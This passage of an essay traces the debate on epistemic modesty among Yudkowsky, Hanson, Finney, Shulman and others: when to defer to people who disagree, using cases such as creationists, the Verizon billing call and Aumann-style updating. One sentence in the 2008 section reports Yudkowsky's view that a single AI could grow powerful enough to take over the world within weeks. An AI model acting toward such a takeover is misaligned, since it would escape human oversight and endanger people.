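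Yudkowsky found the clearest version of this symmetry argument in "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes", where Hanson set out pre-rationality. The obvious reply is that you know perfectly well that the other person is the fool. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounds unconvincing in the abstract, but he thought it was the right answer when facing a creationist.

He defended it with an analogy to dreaming. Dreamers don't know they are dreaming and may even be convinced that they are awake, but people who are awake have no doubt about it, and Yudkowsky thought they shouldn't. If the symmetry argument persuaded you to doubt that you are awake, you would give a lower probability to something true, and your score would fall. He suspected that anyone who tried would do so to seem rational or out of a sense of duty, without really wondering whether they were asleep.

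This shows that one side may be able to tell who is right even when the other can't, but it doesn't help anyone find out which side they are on. Yudkowsky worked out the score only for people who are awake, and a commenter objected that the errors people make in dreams should count too. Suppose you are dreaming on one in ten of the occasions when you feel sure you are awake, and you have only that feeling to go on. The best probability to give for being awake is then 0.9 on every such occasion. To do better when awake, you need some sign that is missing from dreams, and Yudkowsky did not name one. He wrote that a person in this position has "just an (ahem) incommunicable insight". In the thread about Lewis, he had told Hanson's readers that having such an insight means something is wrong.

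Yudkowsky also quoted Russell Wallace, his opponent in the 2005 discussion, who rejected the idea that one person could have been another. Wallace granted that some minds may be too dim or disturbed to know whether they are Wallace or Napoleon, but said it no more follows that he might have been Napoleon than that 3 might have been 7. He added that a rock doesn't know whether it is Wallace or a rock either, and he could not have been a rock.

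Finney's duplicates are the opposite extreme, since you could easily have been your own copy. Most opponents are somewhere in between, and Wallace's remark doesn't show where. Unlike a rock, a creationist has opinions and can explain why he thinks you are mistaken.

### The newborn superintelligence

A thought experiment about overconfidence first turned Yudkowsky against modesty. Suppose that people who feel 99% certain are right only 70% of the time. It had seemed reasonable to him that anyone who feels 99% certain should then say 70%, which matches the table, where 0.7 is the best report when q is 0.7. But he wondered whether a superintelligent AI should lower its own estimates because so many humans are overconfident. When the first one came into existence, almost everyone in history who had believed themselves superintelligent would have been wrong, and most of them would have been psychiatric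 patients who thought they were God.

A superintelligence would have more evidence than the belief alone. It would presumably have a detailed and accurate model of its own mind and track how often its estimates came true. But a patient who hears this can claim to have such a model too, and may sincerely believe it. One could reply that the machine and the patients belong to different reference classes, meaning the groups of cases one counts oneself among when estimating how likely one is to be right. Yudkowsky asked what justifies separating them in this way. He thought that an evolutionist and a creationist also belong to different classes, though he admitted that this sounds "astoundingly arrogant".

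Bayes' rule is part of the justification. Suppose there have been a million deluded patients for one real superintelligence, and the machine performs a feat that only one patient in a billion could perform. The odds are then a thousand to one that it really is a superintelligence. But the machine also has to consider how many patients would only imagine performing the feat. If one in a hundred would, and the machine has only its own impression of success to go on, the odds are ten thousand to one against it. The average reliability of everyone who feels certain is therefore only a starting point, and a person can justify more confidence with evidence that deluded people would not also think they had. Yudkowsky did not say what evidence of this kind he had in his dispute with the creationist.

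### Five levels of customer support

A recorded telephone call prompted Yudkowsky to write the post. George Vaccaro, a Verizon customer, had asked before a trip to Canada what mobile data would cost there. According to Consumerist's *Verizon Doesn’t Know Difference Between Dollars And Cents* (2006), Verizon quoted him 0.002 cents per kilobyte but charged him 0.002 dollars, billing him $71.41 instead of about 71 cents. He disputed the charge through five levels of support. One manager agreed that a dollar differs from a cent, and half a dollar from half a cent, but would not agree that 0.002 dollars differs from 0.002 cents. The floor manager told Vaccaro that everybody he had spoken to had already explained that the charge was correct.

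Yudkowsky asked whether Vaccaro should have started to doubt his arithmetic. If "impossible possible worlds" are used to extend Aumann's theorem to calculations, Bayesians in this position would have agreed. By Jensen's inequality, Vaccaro and the five levels of support would also have improved their average score by averaging their estimates. Yudkowsky asked why these arguments should succeed in other cases if they fail in this one. He called this an argument from personal incredulity, but a good one.

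This is a good argument against a rule that both sides must move to the midpoint in every dispute, but Cowen and Hanson did not propose that rule. In their story about the speeding car, if Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give more weight to what Mary saw.

Unlike van Inwagen, Vaccaro also had a short proof that he could give to anybody. Five hundred kilobytes cost one dollar at 0.002 dollars each and one cent at 0.002 cents each, so if the two prices were the same, a dollar would equal a cent. The representatives were probably all repeating a figure from the same billing system, so their agreement was little stronger evidence than one representative's word. Vaccaro was therefore entitled to a q close to 1.

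Yudkowsky described Vaccaro's quest as futile, but Consumerist reported that Verizon admitted the mistake after five days, apologised and promised to teach its staff the difference. Verizon offered a full refund after the recording attracted publicity, though Techdirt's *Verizon Draws More Attention To Telco's Dubious Math Skills* (2007) notes that the company was still quoting customers the wrong price in mid-December.

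### Scientists who change no plans

Yudkowsky also complained that people who profess modesty tend not to practise it. He imagined a scientist who has spent years on a controversial hypothesis, "like the Modesty Argument itself", and then learns that he should move toward the usual view in his field. The scientist replies that science does better when everyone pursues their own hypothesis, so he may keep working on his even though he no longer believes it. Yudkowsky said he had seen at least two people argue this way.

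Yudkowsky found it suspicious that the argument left every plan unchanged. The scientist's hope of success should have fallen by orders of magnitude, and he had already known about the benefit to science when he made his plans. Yudkowsky compared him to an investor who keeps the same portfolio after the expected returns on some stocks change by a factor of a hundred. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was an attack on the people who hold the view, and that their failure to apply the argument properly does not make it less valid.

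Hanson had already given the scientist a better defence in the thread about Lewis, by distinguishing a person's best current estimate from their choice of ideas to explore. He said that van Inwagen and Bricker might do best to keep exploring the views they first leaned toward, even if they came to think Lewis was more likely to be right. Wei Dai doubted that people would explore as much without the bias, and thought it obvious that unbiased philosophers would produce less philosophy. Hanson agreed that an idea's strongest believers are the most likely to pursue it, but didn't accept that unbiased people would pursue too few ideas. He later applied the distinction to contrarians in *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, suggesting that they disagree with academia about which questions are worth studying.

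Hanson's distinction makes the scientist's position coherent, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. Suppose a project requires an investment of 10 units and returns 1,000 if the hypothesis is true. If the scientist's probability for the hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the expected return falls from 500 to 5, and the project should end. If success would return 10,000, the expected return at 0.005 is still 50, and the scientist can reasonably continue. A scientist who adopts modesty should therefore keep some plans, but it would be odd to keep all of them.

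### Does modesty undermine itself?

Yudkowsky notes in an aside that the modesty argument is itself controversial, which raises a problem that philosophers have studied at length. Many able people reject modesty, so a modest person should apparently lose confidence in modesty. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, had once suggested that advocates could keep arguing for the view without being confident of it, much as Hanson would let van Inwagen go on exploring. He came to think that this underestimated the difficulty.

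Suppose I would give a philosophical theory a probability of 0.9 on the arguments alone, but modesty lowers it to 0.52 because others disagree. I then learn that equally good philosophers reject modesty, and I come to doubt it too. It now seems I lowered my probability too far and should go back above 0.52. But modesty required 0.52, so following it has led me to violate it. The philosopher Adam Elga concluded that this refutes views of this kind, and proposed being modest about everything except the rule for handling disagreement.

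Christensen objects that nobody's reasoning about that rule is specially protected from error. He also argues that the refutation proves too much, because it would equally rule out the principle that you should become less confident if you have thought about a complex question for ten minutes and many smarter people who studied it at length all reached the opposite answer.

His own solution is that rationality includes two ideals that usually work together: taking evidence of your own mistakes seriously, and keeping your beliefs in line with what you think the evidence supports. When the evidence suggests that modesty itself is a mistake, no belief satisfies both ideals, but neither has to be false. He accepts that the most rational beliefs will then sometimes break the laws of probability, which is awkward for anyone who argues for modesty from a theorem about perfect Bayesians.

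### Individual discretion

Yudkowsky ended without a rule for when to be modest. He thought modesty was sometimes a good idea and sometimes not, and he would use his own discretion to decide. He knew he might be biased in his own favour, but being modest in every case seemed much worse. The creationist and Verizon cases support only his rejection of modesty in every case. When a commenter proposed being modest only toward people at least as rational as oneself, Yudkowsky replied that the two sides may also disagree about who is more rational, which creates a second dispute of the same kind. Relying on his own discretion has the same weakness, since the creationist can do that too.

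He also suspected that the problem had an "anthropic flavor", meaning that it depends on how to reason about which of several possible observers one is. Anthropic probabilities still confused him, and he said he could not fully explain how to resolve the modesty argument.

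## The replies by Finney and Hanson, and later restatements

### Finney's coins

Under Yudkowsky's definition as first posted, any two people who disagree should move their estimates toward each other. Finney replied with a case in which that would be a mistake. Someone flips two fair coins out of sight and asks you and a partner how likely it is that both came up heads. You learn how the first coin fell, and your partner learns how the second did. Suppose both are heads. Each of you knows only about your own coin, so you both say 1/2. But anyone who had learned that their coin was tails would have said 0. Each of you can therefore infer that the other's coin is heads, and both estimates rise to 1.

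You and your partner start that story with the same estimate, so Finney added a version in which your estimates differ. You both know that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time and that the second is fair. You have seen only the first coin land heads, so you put the chance that both landed heads at 50%. Your partner has seen only the second land heads and says 60%. The average is 55%, but once you have heard each other's estimates, you should both say 100%. Each estimate rests on a different piece of evidence, and averaging the estimates doesn't combine that evidence.

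This case led Yudkowsky to restrict his definition to human beings with common knowledge of their disagreement. The coin watchers disagree only until each has taken account of the other's estimate, so the new definition excluded them. Finney thought this created a new problem, because common knowledge is the end point of a process of reasoning, and it makes little sense to ask what people should do after reaching it. If A may still shift toward B, then B isn't sure what A's estimate is, so the estimate was never common knowledge. Bayesians with common priors cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement.

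Yudkowsky answered that this was why he had specified human beings, who often do find themselves in this position. He was using the term more loosely than Finney, to mean the ordinary situation in which two people have finished arguing and both know that neither is convinced. In the strict sense, the amended rule tells people to change estimates that have by definition stopped changing. LessWrong, the site that now hosts Yudkowsky's essays, has a wiki entry called *Modesty Argument* whose definition uses "rational agents" where he wrote "human beings", so Finney's objection applies again.

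### Whether anyone held the view

Finney also doubted that anybody would defend the rule as stated, at least on the basis of Aumann's work. Another commenter agreed, saying that supporters of a similar rule asked people to shift their beliefs only when both sides seemed to be honestly trying to reason as Bayesians, and that none of them wanted to ignore evidence about who was doing so. Cowen and Hanson, for example, had told readers to look for signs of self-deception.

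Yudkowsky said he was the wrong person to define a view he rejected. He asked Hanson and Finney what procedure they recommended and, if he had invented a straw man, what the real version was. He asked, for instance, what van Inwagen should have done when he found that David Lewis was unmoved. Yudkowsky thought the obvious answer was to shift step by step, which he was willing to do with equals. He began to have doubts when the dispute was about who was more rational, because he would then wonder whether the other person belonged in the same reference class.

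A commenter, Douglas, suggested copying what Bayesians do instead of the agreement they reach. You model the other person and ask how they could have come to disagree. Creationists and customer service agents may be far from Bayesian, but you can still learn from their behaviour until you can model them. Van Inwagen's case was different, because he accepted Lewis as a peer who had already taken his arguments into account. Another commenter added that Aumann's strong result depends on a kind of mirroring, in which each person's refusal to move gains weight because he knows what the other's refusal means. Without it, one should compare the information on each side, perhaps with some modesty, but "it's hard to draw a firm rule".

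One later commenter proposed a rule. Suppose you give a claim 90%, someone else gives it 10%, and you think this person is right three times in four. You weight their estimate by three quarters and your own by one quarter, which gives 30%. For a creationist whom you expect to be right one time in ten, the same calculation gives 82%. The commenter admitted that this leaves out your own fallibility. The rule also behaves oddly when both people use it. If the other person thinks equally well of you, they move to 70%, so you have swapped sides and still disagree. Each repetition halves the gap, and you both approach 50%.

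### Hanson's demand for a marker

Hanson replied that one can criticise a belief without knowing exactly how to compute a better one. Suppose Yudkowsky gave A a probability of 0.3 and not-A a probability of 0.9. These add up to 1.2, so something is wrong. Hanson might suggest dividing both by 1.2, which gives 0.25 and 0.75. Even if Yudkowsky knew of cases where the right numbers were clearly 0.3 and 0.7, that would not justify 0.3 and 0.9. Hanson said he would likewise suggest moving to a middle belief to show that reasonable options were available.

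This is a good answer to the demand for a procedure, and it means Hanson was not defending the midpoint as a rule. The comparison is weaker as a criticism of the individual, because someone whose probabilities add up to 1.2 has certainly made a mistake, while the mistake in a disagreement may be entirely the other person's.

Hanson then turned to Yudkowsky's examples of the dreamer, the superintelligence, the creationist and Verizon, in which one side could reasonably find it obvious that the other was completely wrong. He was willing to grant that such cases exist, but asked how a person can tell when he is in one. Merely having the impression is "a very unreliable indicator", he argued, and people are far too quick to assume that they are in such a case. Until we find a reason to think that we make this mistake less than others do, he concluded, we should use the excuse less often than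 we are at first inclined to.

Simple arithmetic supports him. In a yes-or-no dispute where both sides feel that they are obviously right, exactly one side is right, so the feeling is correct half the time. Someone who wants to be 85% sure needs a further sign that is nearly six times as common among people who are right as among people who are wrong. Hanson advises using the excuse "less often" but doesn't say how much less, and his advice has no effect on someone who believes he already has such a sign.

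### Carl's answer

A commenter whom Hanson addressed as Carl tried to supply the signs. He was probably Carl Shulman, whose first post on Overcoming Bias appeared on 15 December 2006, according to the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. Carl said that we often have independent information about who is more rational, and that one side can sometimes predict what the other will say, in which case hearing it adds little.

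He left the dreamers aside and went through the other cases:

- A patient may claim to have a detailed model of his own mind, but he cannot convincingly describe it or perform feats of superintelligence for other people. A real superintelligence could easily do both.
- Creationists, Carl said, score lower than their opponents on IQ, general knowledge and awareness of cognitive biases, and hold more dubious beliefs of other kinds. The exceptions have mostly been under strong social pressure, such as childhood indoctrination. Creationists would find this pattern very hard to explain, and their opponents would not.
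- The Verizon customer could consult objective measures of his own mathematical ability, such as SAT scores and contest results.

Carl described a case where incommunicable insight could count as evidence. If creationists accuse their opponents of conscious bad faith and the opponents don't accuse them of the same, the opponents know they are sincere but cannot prove it to anyone else. This is better private evidence than van Inwagen's, because a person is in an unusually good position to know whether he is lying. But it refutes only the charge of lying, since a sincere person can still be wrong about evolution.

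Hanson put the deluded patients in the same class as parrots and chatbots. So many observers can see that something is wrong with them that self-interest probably has little influence on the judgment. On creationism, he would usually go with the rough middle of expert opinion, though he admitted that choosing the experts was difficult. He thought the Verizon call reflected a selection effect, since Verizon is probably right in most disputes with customers and the ones people hear about are not typical.

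The reply to Hanson on the choice of experts was that one should keep narrowing the group to those who show more signs of rationality, until it is so small that random noise outweighs the gain in quality. Instead of stopping at college graduates, one could ask science PhDs, members of elite scientific societies or Nobel winners. One reason to stop earlier would be that the elite is unrepresentative in some other way. For example, elite scientists come disproportionately from non-Christian families, though one can adjust for that.

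Carl accepted that a person who knows only that he is in a dispute with Verizon should expect to be wrong. But the customer may also know that he is in the top 1% at mathematics and is applying well-tested arithmetic, while the representatives are less able at mathematics and are all reading from the same computer display. The representatives also have a motive not to give way, since conceding would mean admitting a corporate mistake and setting a precedent for cutting many other bills by 99%. Another commenter thought the customer could apply the modesty argument and still conclude that he was almost certainly right, if he also counted what people outside Verizon think about dollars and cents.

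Anyone can pick such details to favour himself. Carl acknowledged this and said the best balance between using more context and guarding against self-serving bias was largely an empirical question. That is a better basis for the dispute than a feeling of obviousness, which nobody can check from the inside. Somebody could check how often people with high test scores turn out to be right when they overrule a company's staff.

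Shulman's post of 15 December, *Meme Lineages and Expert Consensus*, is about whether experts form their opinions independently. Caesarean section rates vary greatly between regions of the United States, apparently because new doctors copy the customs of the places where they train. If you can predict a doctor's view from her medical school and residency, hearing it tells you little. Shulman therefore recommended paying less attention to how many experts hold a view and more to which views experts switch to. If the evidence favours one school of thought, people from other schools should switch to it disproportionately often, and newcomers who meet both sets of ideas should choose it more often. The LessWrong Wiki's *Meme lineage* applies this to modesty, allowing people to discount beliefs that spread mainly for social reasons. If a creationist says that biologists merely copy their professors,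 counting converts in both directions would test the claim.

### The disagreement of 2008

By 2008 Yudkowsky believed that he and Hanson both thought two rationalists should not agree to disagree, but they were doing so anyway. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might go from weak to powerful enough to take over the world within weeks. Hanson expected much faster economic growth but, as Yudkowsky understood him, a world otherwise like the present one. Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part was exposing the true sources of each person's beliefs, and that each would have to do this for himself because it is very hard to see inside someone else's head. He suspected that disagreements often last because, when you try to take the other person's view into account, you run into something that you seem to know can't be right. Hanson had called this impression unreliable. Yudkowsky doubted that they would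 ever finish the conversation.

That December, in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", he worked out how one reasoner should treat another's estimate. If a reliable reasoner assigns 80% probability to a fair coin having come up heads, it must have evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1. Suppose you say 80% and the other reasoner, who has separate evidence, replies 25%. That answer, which is odds of 1 to 3, already takes your evidence into account, so the other reasoner's own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1. You should accept 25%, because it combines both sets of evidence. On its evidence alone, the other reasoner would have said about 8%. Averaging that with your 80% gives 44%, which is wrong, as the midpoint was with Finney's coins.

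This works only if the other reasoner accepts your evidence at face value. Perhaps your arguments felt like 40 to 1 for heads and you cut them to 4 to 1 to allow for your own irrationality, but the other reasoner thinks you should have cut them to 2 to 1. Its reply of 25% then implies that its own evidence favours tails by only 6 to 1. If you think the further discount was wrong, you combine 4 to 1 for heads with 6 to 1 for tails and get 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which doesn't follow from his odds.) The gap between 25% and 40% comes entirely from disagreement about how far to trust your reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that such disputes could in theory be resolved at this level, but that in practice "the argument trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

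He allowed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person has clearly made flawed arguments, clearly hasn't taken yours into account, or clearly trusts themselves too much while you have discounted your own beliefs fairly. He warned that creationists use all three, which was one reason he insisted on "clearly". He also suggested that if the failing isn't obvious even to outside onlookers, you perhaps shouldn't be confident that it settles the matter. This test comes closer to the marker Hanson had asked for than anything in the 2006 post, though it depends on who the onlookers are.

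Finney accepted none of the three, writing that "there is no respectful way to agree to disagree." He thought the first and third amounted to calling the other person irrational. The second, in his view, did not explain the disagreement, because a rational person who keeps a view without studying your arguments presumably has good reasons that you are missing.

About a year later, another commenter objected to Hanson that evolution has probably given people random differences in their priors and in how they compute, and that nobody knows how to resolve these differences. Two people might then disagree honestly and reasonably, the commenter argued, and should use a debate to find out exactly where they differ. Hanson replied that you can always resolve a disagreement by moving toward the other person's opinion. If failing to do so reduces your average accuracy, he said, he felt entitled to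 call the failure irrational. The commenter asked how far you should move, and what the average was over.

The second question goes back to the creationist's contract. If the average is taken over the two people in a dispute, moving toward the other's view may be mere altruism, as Yudkowsky had said. If it is taken over all the disputes in which one person feels equally sure, moving is in that person's own interest, unless he can tell which of those disputes he is right about.

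### Yudkowsky and Gregory Lewis in 2017

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "Against Modest Epistemology", a chapter of a book he published in 2017. He restated the results of Aumann and of Cowen and Hanson without disputing them, but the modesty he now argued against was broader. It was a wariness of relying on your own understanding over other people's, summed up in the warning that you can't expect to do something unusual because you may be deluding yourself into thinking you are better than others. One reader complained that he was confusing modesty with going along with the majority.

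The book proposed an alternative that Yudkowsky called inadequacy analysis. Economists expect market prices to be hard to beat because so many people profit from correcting them. Yudkowsky extended this idea to other areas of life, asking where to expect similar efficiency and where not to. In effect this is another marker, based on the incentives of the people you disagree with rather than on how sure you feel. Carl had used the same kind of evidence when he pointed out what a concession would cost Verizon.

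In an online discussion, one participant reduced the book's position to two claims. The first is that in a reasonably large number of cases, the apparent experts are so poorly placed to find the truth that a reasonable outsider could do better. The second, which Hanson had asked Yudkowsky to justify in 2006, is that we can reliably identify these cases. The first claim could be true without helping anyone if people who think they have found such a case are usually wrong.

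Gregory Lewis took the opposite side the same year in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argued that in most cases people should pay almost no attention to the view they find most persuasive and should instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. He aimed this particularly at the rationalist community and at effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

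In his example, Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They are equally reliable and have argued until each knows all the other's reasons, but Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows only their estimates and that they are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. Over thousands of such disputes, averaging their estimates would give him a smaller error than leaning toward one of them. If six in ten of the trees are oaks, for instance, the average squared error is 0.24 for always saying 0.6, and 0.28 for always saying 0.8 or always saying 0.4.

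Finney's coin example doesn't undermine this one, because Adam and Beatrice have no separate evidence left to combine. But Lewis stipulates that they are equals, and Yudkowsky had said in 2006 that he was happy to compromise with someone he saw as an equal. Yudkowsky and the creationist, however, would each deny that the other was an equal.
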